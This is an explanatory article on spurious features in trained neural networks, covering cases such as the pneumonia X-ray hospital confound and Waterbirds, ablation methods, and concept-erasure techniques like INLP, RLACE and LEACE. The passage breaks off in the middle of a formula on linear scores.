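# Removing spurious features from trained neural networks, and how a feature comes to be called spurious

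## Networks that are right for unintended reasons

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The trained network can be accurate for reasons its developers did not intend. An image network may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a network that sorts job applicants may rely on gender. Researchers call such signals shortcuts or spurious correlations, and they have developed ways to find and switch off the parts of a trained network that carry them.

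### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a much-cited case from medicine, a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

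The likely reason is that pneumonia rates differed between the two hospitals' patients. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so anyone who knows which hospital an X-ray came from can make a decent guess without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays purely by their hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to distinguish X-rays from the same hospital, and the network's AUC fell to 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

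Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. On some X-rays, heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its answers highlighted a metal token in the corner of the picture, which technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. These tokens often looked different between hospitals.

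The token is the best-known part of the story, but retellings tend to be imprecise about it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, both write as if the heatmaps came from the pneumonia network, but they came from the network trained to identify hospitals. The claim that the pneumonia network also used hospital origin is an inference from its scores. Painting over the token would probably have changed little, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

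The inference is a good one, though, because Zech and colleagues also tested it by experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a 5% pneumonia rate at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The more the hospital gave away about the disease, the better the network did at home and the worse it did elsewhere. (The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough.)

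In the working sense, a spurious feature is one that a model uses and that someone judges it should not use. Here, hospital origin is the spurious feature, and signs of disease in the lungs are the core feature, the one the developers intend the model to use. "Feature" means a property that the network represents internally; the piece of metal in the picture is an input feature. This definition of "spurious" depends on someone's judgement, and stricter ones are based on statistics or causes.

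Another common name for the problem is "Clever Hans", after a horse that could supposedly count. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that Hans was a scientific sensation around 1900, but careful examination showed that he was picking up his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see a face, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine-learning systems. In one standard example, many of the horse photographs in a well-known image-recognition contest bore a copyright tag that a classifier could use instead of the horse, and neither organisers nor participants noticed for years.

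### Layers, activations and directions

Repairing a network requires changing its internal computation, which happens in stages called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. It multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called that layer's activation.

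An activation of, say, 500 numbers is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, and similar inputs often produce nearby points. Suppose someone runs a thousand X-rays from each hospital through the network and records the activations at one layer. If the two hospitals' activations form separate clusters, an arrow from one cluster towards the other gives a concept direction, which is a direction in activation space along which activations change when a concept (here "taken at Mount Sinai") is present.

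A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a network's activations. It usually computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant, and classifies the concept as present when the result is above zero. With $w = (1, -2)$ and $b = 0$, the activation $(5, 1)$ scores 3, so the concept is classified as present, while $(1, 2)$ scores −3, so it is classified as absent. Researchers often take the direction of $w$ as the concept direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network's answer depends on it.

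Each neuron, an individual number in an activation, is also a direction, running along one axis of the space. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that a single neuron rarely stands for a single concept, such as "hospital" or "cloudy lung". Much of the technical work on repair therefore consists of finding better units than neurons.

### Why training allows it

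Standard training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average error over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the network's answer is far from the label. The sum has no term for lungs or for the reason behind an answer, so training can make the network use any signal that lowers the error, whether or not it comes from the lungs.

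In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would naturally go by shape, but nothing in the training data favors that rule over the other two. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule.

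Networks trained on realistic tasks can also be right for unintended reasons. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. *Navigating Shortcuts* explains that the algorithm often finds an unintended function because the spurious signal may be simpler to learn or less noisy than the intended one. Both reasons seem plausible for photographs of birds, where the bird can be small or half hidden while the lake behind it fills the frame.

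### Two test beds

To study repairs, researchers need data in which they know the unwanted signal in advance. For images, the usual choice is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took an existing collection of bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird, and sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) and landbirds (all the rest). Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

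Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds. It classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0% in its worst group. It classified nearly all the training images correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, which suggests that it had memorised those 56 instead of learning from them what a waterbird looks like.

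Waterbirds is a small dataset in which three landbird species are wrongly labeled "waterbird". *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses the dataset but corrects this known mistake.

For text, many researchers use *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a large archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The first sentence of each biography supplies the label, and the classifier has to predict the occupation from the remaining text.

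Gender is the unwanted signal, and it affects the predictions. A simple classifier that used only the words occurring in a biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier identified, so recruiting with it would have worsened an existing imbalance.

Cleaning the text solves only part of the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and trained again. The gaps between men and women shrank with almost no loss of accuracy, but for some occupations they stayed large. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a separate classifier could still predict gender from the cleaned text 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Words like "husband" and "mother" helped it do so, and so many other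 words correlate weakly with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. As with the metal token, the signal was spread too widely to remove from the input.

### Averages that hide a failing group

The Waterbirds result shows how uninformative an average can be. The invented counts below are for a network tested on 1,000 pictures with the same 95-to-5 split as the training data.

| | On water | On land |
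|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 470 of 475 correct (98.9%) | 8 of 25 correct (32%) |
| **Landbirds** | 12 of 25 correct (48%) | 470 of 475 correct (98.9%) |

The network classifies 960 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, an accuracy of 96%. It gets two out of three waterbirds on land wrong, but there are only 25 of them, so these errors barely lower the average. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the network does worst, in this case 32%. It has become a standard measure for evaluating repairs, but someone must decide which groups to count before it can be computed.

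Suppose the two rare cells are empty in the training data, so every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. This is perfect confounding, in which the spurious and core features always occur together in the training set and the labels therefore cannot be used to distinguish them. In the 95-to-5 case, a network that uses only the background gets 5% of the training pictures wrong, and training can adjust the network to reduce those errors. Under perfect confounding, it classifies every training picture correctly, as does a network that uses only the bird.

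Marks and colleagues made such a set from Bias in Bios by keeping only male professors and female nurses, so that the profession labels also matched gender exactly. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict profession, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

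*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to produce pictures of dogs in various landscapes. In some versions of the dataset, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only against one pair of backgrounds, and labradors and corgis only against another. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds.

### Why repair a trained model

The standard remedy for a spurious correlation is better data. A developer can collect more pictures of waterbirds on land, or give the existing ones more weight in training. Sagawa and colleagues did the latter by training the network to minimise the error of its worst group instead of the average error. Together with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, with the average still at 96.6%. But someone must first label the background of every training picture, and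 every group must contain at least a few pictures. In medicine, filling the rare groups could mean gathering and labelling X-rays from more hospitals. Under perfect confounding the rare groups are empty, so there are no examples to reweight.

Marks and colleagues argue that this situation is less artificial than it looks. Examples of different classes may come from different sources, so the source always predicts the class. They also raise a concern about language models that developers train with human ratings on easy tasks and then use on harder ones. What the rater approves of and what is desirable may predict the training ratings equally well, even if they differ on the harder tasks.

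If the labels cannot separate the two signals and no new labels are available, a person can still look inside the trained network. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such procedure, in which someone inspects the internal components behind a classifier's predictions and removes those that respond to something irrelevant, such as feminine pronouns. This raises two different kinds of question. The first is technical and concerns how to remove a feature from a trained network so that the network stops using it, keeps its other abilities and does not relearn it.

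In the procedure just described, the person doing the inspecting also decides which features are irrelevant and should be removed. *Navigating Shortcuts* illustrates this with the birds. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant signal and the bird the spurious one, yet on a perfectly confounded training set no labels would have to change.

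## Ablating a component and erasing a direction

Once a researcher decides that a network should not use the lake behind a bird to classify it, they can intervene on the network's activations. Ablation replaces the value of an internal component, such as a neuron, with a fixed or unrelated value, so that the component no longer carries information about the input. Concept erasure starts with a labelled concept instead of a component, and changes the whole activation until a stated class of probes can no longer predict the concept from it. Both methods can leave the weights unchanged and add a small computation between two layers.

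### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Suppose a toy network outputs $2a_1 + a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the values of its two components. On one input $a = (1, 3)$, so the output is 5. Zero ablation of $a_2$ sets it to 0, and the output falls to 2. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. If that average is 2, the output falls only to 4. Resampling ablation sets $a_2$ to the value it takes on another input, picked at random. If that value is 1, the output is 3. The output depends on which input is picked, so it makes sense to average over many draws.

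Zero and mean ablation give different results here because $a_2$ contributes 3 units, 2 of which are present on an average input. Mean ablation removes only the 1 unit particular to this input, while zero ablation removes all 3. Using zero therefore assumes that zero is the component's neutral value. That is reasonable for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent, which is zero on most inputs, but less so for a neuron that usually stays near 2, because training fitted the later layers to values near 2 and a zero may fall outside the range they received.

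Mean ablation assumes that a component's average value is neutral, but whether it is depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a component has the value 4 for water backgrounds and 0 for land, and three quarters of the pictures show land. The mean is 1, so after mean ablation the component's value for every picture is closer to the land value than to the water value. Its value no longer varies with the background, but it may still push every prediction slightly towards "landbird".

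The mean can also be a value that never occurs. If a later neuron computes $\max(0, a - 3)$ from this component, it outputs 1 for real pictures of water and 0 for real pictures of land, but always 0 under mean ablation. Resampling avoids this because it inserts only values that the network really produces. However, the inserted value may clash with the rest of the activation, for example when one component has its lake value while its neighbours have their forest values. Using resampling means assuming that such mixtures are harmless.

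All three options also exist for larger components, such as the attention heads in a language model. An attention head moves information from one word position to another, and a researcher can replace its entire output, which is a list of numbers. Marks and colleagues used mean ablation to check whether a small set of components explains how a language model matches verbs to their subjects. They replaced the output of each component outside the set with its average over sentences from the same task, so the ablated model kept general information about the task but lost the details of the particular sentence.

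### Ranking components by their effect

Before ablating anything for good, a researcher wants to know which components matter. The usual measure is the indirect effect. Let $m$ be a number computed from the network's output, $x_{\text{clean}}$ the input of interest and $x_{\text{patch}}$ a second input for comparison. The indirect effect of a component $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

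Here $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the component's value on the second input, and "do" means setting the component by hand while the network runs on the first input. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the clean input is "The teacher", the patch input is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If giving one neuron its value from "The teachers" raises $m$ a lot, that neuron strongly influences the choice of verb. When there is no natural second input, they set the component to zero instead, so the indirect effect is that of a zero ablation. For $a_2$ in the toy network, this effect is 2 − 5 = −3.

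Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the network for every component. That is slow when there are many of them, and Marks and colleagues had 32,768 latents for each activation of 512 numbers. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs by an estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as $a$ changes, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant between the old value of $a$ and the new one. Three passes are enough to rank every component in the network. Two are ordinary runs, one on each input, which give the values of every component. The third is a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, which gives all the gradients at once.

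The estimate is exact for the toy network, where the gradient of $a_2$ is 1 everywhere and the change is −3. It can be far off when a curve flattens out. If $m = \min(a, 2)$ and $a$ goes from 3 to 0, the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimate is 0, although $m$ falls by 2. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most latents but too low near the input of the model, so they switched to a slower version that averages the gradient at ten points between the two values. In the flattening example, the gradient is 1 at seven of the ten points and 0 at the rest, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1.

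Even an exact indirect effect can mislead if two components do the same job. If $m = \max(a_1, a_2)$ and both components are at 3, ablating either one alone leaves $m$ at 3, but ablating both reduces it to 0.

### SAE latents and the error term

A sparse autoencoder supplies better units for this kind of work than single neurons. It is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's activation, from here on $z$, as

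$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(z)$$

Each latent $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i(z)$ that depends on the input. The bias $b$ is the same for every input, and the error term $\varepsilon(z)$ is what the other terms don't reproduce. Training lowers both the size of the error and a penalty on the strengths, so only a few latents have a strength above zero for any one input.

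Suppose the activation is $z = (2.3, 0.9)$, with one latent of strength 1 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, another of strength 1.5 along $(1, 0)$, and a bias of $(0.1, 0.1)$. These add up to $(2.2, 0.9)$, which leaves an error of $(0.1, 0)$. Ablating the first latent subtracts only its contribution, so the activation becomes $(1.7, 0.1)$. The ablation has no effect on inputs where the latent is already zero.

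In the verb experiments of Marks and colleagues, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors the latents, because each error term counts as one component although it is a whole list of numbers. Crowdworkers also rated the latents as easier to interpret than neurons, which matters for SHIFT, a procedure in which a person reads descriptions of the latents and picks the ones to ablate.

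A researcher who selects components by their labels can only keep or remove the error term as a whole, because it has no parts that anyone could label. In these autoencoders it made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, yet removing the error terms from the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model. The error evidently contains information the model needs, and it could also contain part of an unwanted concept. Ablating every latent labelled "gender" removes the gender information that the dictionary captured, but any remainder in $\varepsilon(z)$ passes to the next layer.

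### Projecting out a direction

Concept erasure doesn't need a dictionary, only activations with labels that state whether the concept is present. In its simplest form it removes a single concept direction $v$ of length 1:

$$z' = z - \langle z, v\rangle\, v$$

The inner product $\langle z, v\rangle$ measures how far $z$ extends along $v$, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $v$ from $z$. For $z = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the projection subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. A probe along $v$ now outputs 0 for every input.

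The first coordinate shrank from 2 to 0.8, although only $v$ was the target. The two directions overlap, so removing one completely also removes part of the other. If the first coordinate encoded beak shape, a later layer would receive a weaker beak signal. This loss of useful information is the main drawback of erasure, and much of the later work on erasure is about keeping it small.

The other difficulty is finding $v$. Early work on gender in word vectors (fixed lists of numbers that represent words) calculated it from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". Hand-picked pairs miss most of what a probe can find. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) removed up to ten directions built from such pairs, and a linear classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words about as well as before.

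### Iterative nullspace projection

An obvious improvement is to let a probe find the directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the direction of its weights disappears. They now lie in the classifier's null space, the set of points where its weights contribute nothing to the score.
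3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

One round isn't enough, even though the first classifier is the best one available. To see why, suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first responds to both water in the background and brightness, and the second responds only to brightness. Half of the pictures show water and average $(1, 0)$, and the other half show land and average $(-1, 0)$. Within each group, a picture one unit higher on the second coordinate is on average 0.75 higher on the first.

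The best linear classifier for water subtracts 0.75 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the shared effect of brightness. Scaled to length 1, its direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Projecting out this direction moves the average water picture to $(0.36, 0.48)$ and the average land picture to $(-0.36, -0.48)$. The averages are still 1.2 apart, compared with 2 before, so a new classifier can still separate the groups to some extent and INLP needs another round. A second round would remove everything that is left, because there are only two coordinates.

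Real data can take many rounds of projection. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 on word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two genders fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is no better than chance. A small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%.

### The minimax version

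INLP asks at every step which direction predicts the concept best. The better target is the direction whose removal leaves the remaining classifiers worst off. This is the idea behind relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), the method of the 2022 paper by Ravfogel and colleagues. It sets up a game between a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that may remove $k$ directions:

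$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_{n} \ell(c_n,\, \theta^\top P z_n)$$

Here $c_n$ is the concept label of example $n$, and $\ell$ is again the loss. Training alternates between a small change to $\theta$ that lowers the loss and one to $P$ that raises it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes $P$ hard to search for. RLACE therefore also allows matrices that weaken a direction without removing it (hence "relaxed" in the name). Ravfogel and colleagues report that the search still ends close to a true projection.

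In the water example, the direction to erase is $(1, 0)$, the difference between the two group averages. Erasing it leaves only the brightness coordinate, which averages 0 in both groups, so no linear classifier can use it to tell the groups apart.

The comparison of the two methods used the Bias in Bios dataset and activations from BERT, a language model that turns each biography into a list of numbers. Each list was first compressed to 300 numbers, so the 100 directions that INLP removes are a third of the space.

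| Method | Directions removed | Linear classifier's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 99.3% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% |
| Always guessing the more common gender | – | 53.5% |

Erasing one well-chosen direction worked as well as erasing a hundred. This result corrected the same research group's earlier belief that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions, which they had inferred from INLP's many rounds. But *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* repeats the earlier warning about nonlinear classifiers, which still recovered gender from word vectors with over 90% accuracy after RLACE had removed it.

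*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projects out the difference between the two group averages, which makes the game unnecessary too. On word vectors, this single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that explains why the averages suffice. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the squared error and the standard losses for training classifiers. The theorem states that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class of the concept has the same average activation, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the activation has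 zero covariance with the concept label.

If all groups share the same average activation, no linear predictor achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation, and because the loss is convex, the average loss over the group is at least the loss of that average output. Replacing the predictor with its constant output at the shared average therefore never increases the loss. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant predictor lowers the standard classification loss.

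Many projections make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. It has a formula and needs no training:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W (z - \mu)$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average $\mu$. The matrix $W$ then whitens the data, stretching and squeezing the space until the activations vary equally in all directions. In the whitened space, $P$ picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The result is the part that a linear probe could use, which LEACE subtracts from the original activation.

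In the water example, LEACE turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(0.75 z_2, z_2)$. A picture at $(2, 2)$ moves to $(1.5, 2)$, whereas RLACE or the simple mean projection would move it to $(0, 2)$. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that comes from brightness and removes the rest. Its projection is called "oblique" because it doesn't move points perpendicularly onto the space that remains. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE is optimal among affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and EleutherAI, the organisation that published their code, later extended the result to arbitrary functions of the activation.

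LEACE also removes few dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that if a developer retrains a linear last layer on the erased activations, without a penalty on large weights, all erasures that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions, wherever they leave the activations. The water example agrees with this, since $(0, z_2)$ and $(0.75 z_2, z_2)$ contain the same information for a new linear layer. If the layer stays frozen, the predictions can differ, because its weights still use the first coordinate. For that case Holstege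 and colleagues designed SPLICE, a variant that also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of the main task.

The difference can be large in frozen language models. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of a model, starting with the first and fitting each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones. Erasers fitted separately on the original model may fail when used together, because each one changes the input of all later layers. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text before erasure, 1.73 after LEACE, and 3.24 after SAL, a method that removes the same kind of directions by perpendicular projection. Removing equally many random directions left the figure at 0.69. Someone who used only SAL would have attributed damage caused by the method to the loss of part of speech.

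### Where the guarantee stops

LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can predict the erased feature better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear probes or to other data.

Erasure is limited first by the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe trained and tested on that same data will fail by construction, so its failure is no evidence that the erasure works on new inputs. On new inputs, the group averages differ slightly by chance, and a probe may pick up the difference. The squared size of this difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples.

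The theorem's claim that no linear probe beats a constant score applies to convex losses, and accuracy isn't one. For example, if one group has activations −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, so the theorem applies. Yet the rule "positive means the second group" is right four times out of six. A probe trained in the usual way, by minimizing a convex loss, wouldn't find this rule because a constant score minimizes its loss.

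The restriction to linear probes is more serious. If one group lies at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the other at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, both groups average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates still identifies the group every time, because it is $1$ for the first group and $-1$ for the second. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the same point with a similar four-point example. Nonlinear layers after the erasure can in principle recover the concept, so the guarantee covers only erasure just before a linear last layer, and Ravfogel and colleagues advise using linear erasure only there.

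Erasure can also leave a concept recoverable within subgroups. *Null It Out* noted that a classifier may fail to recover gender across a whole dataset of biographies but still recover it among the nurses. INLP can be adapted to this problem by training each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. He et al. proved that the problem is unavoidable for LEACE whenever the concept correlates with the task.

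The medical example used by He and colleagues is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. The tube is a known shortcut for classifiers that should detect the disease. In their data, 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. If a linear score for the disease averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, with or without a tube, it averages 0.88 over the patients with a tube and 0.11 over the others. Linear guarding requires these two averages to be equal. If the score is to keep its gap of 1 between sick and healthy patients in both groups, patients with a tube must score 0.77 lower on average than patients with the same diagnosis but no tube. The tube can then be detected from the score within each diagnosis. He and colleagues did find the tube detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. They propose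 a variant that equalises the averages separately for sick and healthy patients, which leaves the overall correlation between tube and disease visible.

If gender and profession are perfectly confounded, so that every professor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman, linearly erasing gender also erases profession. The two sets of labels are identical, so their covariances with the activations are too. The variant for separate diagnoses doesn't help, because it needs both kinds of patient within each diagnosis. The researcher needs labelled examples from elsewhere, or another way to identify the unwanted component, such as having someone read through the latents.

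### Nonlinear erasure

Extending the guarantee to nonlinear probes has proved hard. One approach uses a kernel to map the activations into a larger space, where a linear classifier corresponds to a nonlinear one in the original space, and solves the RLACE game there. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tried this with several kernels. It hid the concept from classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it. Adversarial training, which trains a network to defeat a classifier that is trained alongside it, has a similar weakness. In the BERT experiments of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, the classifier used in training fell almost to chance accuracy, but a new one trained afterwards identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

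Newer methods compare whole distributions instead of averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection after which the two groups are indistinguishable. They measure the remaining difference between groups A and B by

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AB}, \qquad k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

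The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 for distant ones, with $\sigma$ setting what counts as distant. Each $\bar{k}$ is an average over pairs from the groups in its subscript. The measure is zero only if the distributions coincide. For the four-point example with $\sigma = 1$ it is about 0.75, so it detects a difference between the groups even though their averages are equal. Dropping either coordinate brings it to zero, since both groups then consist of the points 1 and −1, but this loses one of the two dimensions. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer allows more thorough removal but preserves less information. Because the search doesn't enforce equal averages exactly, Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that applies a LEACE projection first.

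They still describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem, and two papers from 2026 support this. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that a suitable classifier can partly recover the concept after earlier nonlinear methods, including ones that retrain the language model. Their method trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between activations and concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise finds that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Claims that no classifier can recover an erased concept are usually based on tests with a limited set of classifiers.

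Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

Even complete erasure would not solve the subgroup problem. He and colleagues proved that if a concept correlates with the task, activations that are independent of the concept but still useful for the task must contain information about the concept once the task label is known. Across the whole set of X-rays, the activations would not reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, but a doctor who knew the diagnosis could use them to guess more accurately than from the diagnosis alone.

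## Encoding a concept and relying on it

A layer encodes a concept if some probe can read it from the layer's activations. The network relies on the concept if changing only the concept changes the network's output. A network can encode a concept without relying on it. Erasure aims to make a concept unreadable from the activations, whereas a developer who wants a bird classifier to ignore the lake usually wants its answer not to depend on the lake.

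### A résumé screener that can detect gender

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may represent an applicant's gender, but gender should not affect the score. Suppose the layer before the score has two coordinates, one for experience and one for gender, with 1 for women and −1 for men. Screener A computes the score as 2 × experience, and screener B computes it as 2 × experience − 0.5 × gender. If a woman and a man both have 3 units of experience, screener A gives each of them 6, but screener B gives the woman 5.5 and the man 6.5. The activations are the same in both screeners, so a probe detects gender perfectly in both. Swapping only the gender coordinate changes B's score by 1 point and leaves A's unchanged.

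A tester can make the swap in the text of the résumé, or inside the network by replacing the gender coordinate with another applicant's. Either kind of swap can give a wrong result. Someone who changes "she" to "he" but leaves "husband" has changed only part of the gender signal, and a screener that relies on the rest would pass. Inside the network, the swap can change too much. If the gender direction overlaps with the experience direction, the swap also changes experience, and a screener that does not use gender would still fail.

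There are good reasons to reduce a network's reliance on a concept but leave its encoding of the concept intact. Erasing the direction that encodes the concept can damage other signals that overlap with it, and the network may need the concept for another purpose. For instance, a chatbot has to recognise harmfulness to refuse harmful requests.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Let the rest of the network compute a linear score $s(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b$ from the activation $z$. If a change in the concept moves the activation by an amount $d$ along the concept direction $v$, the score changes by

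$$s(z + d\,v) - s(z) = d\,\langle w, v\rangle$$

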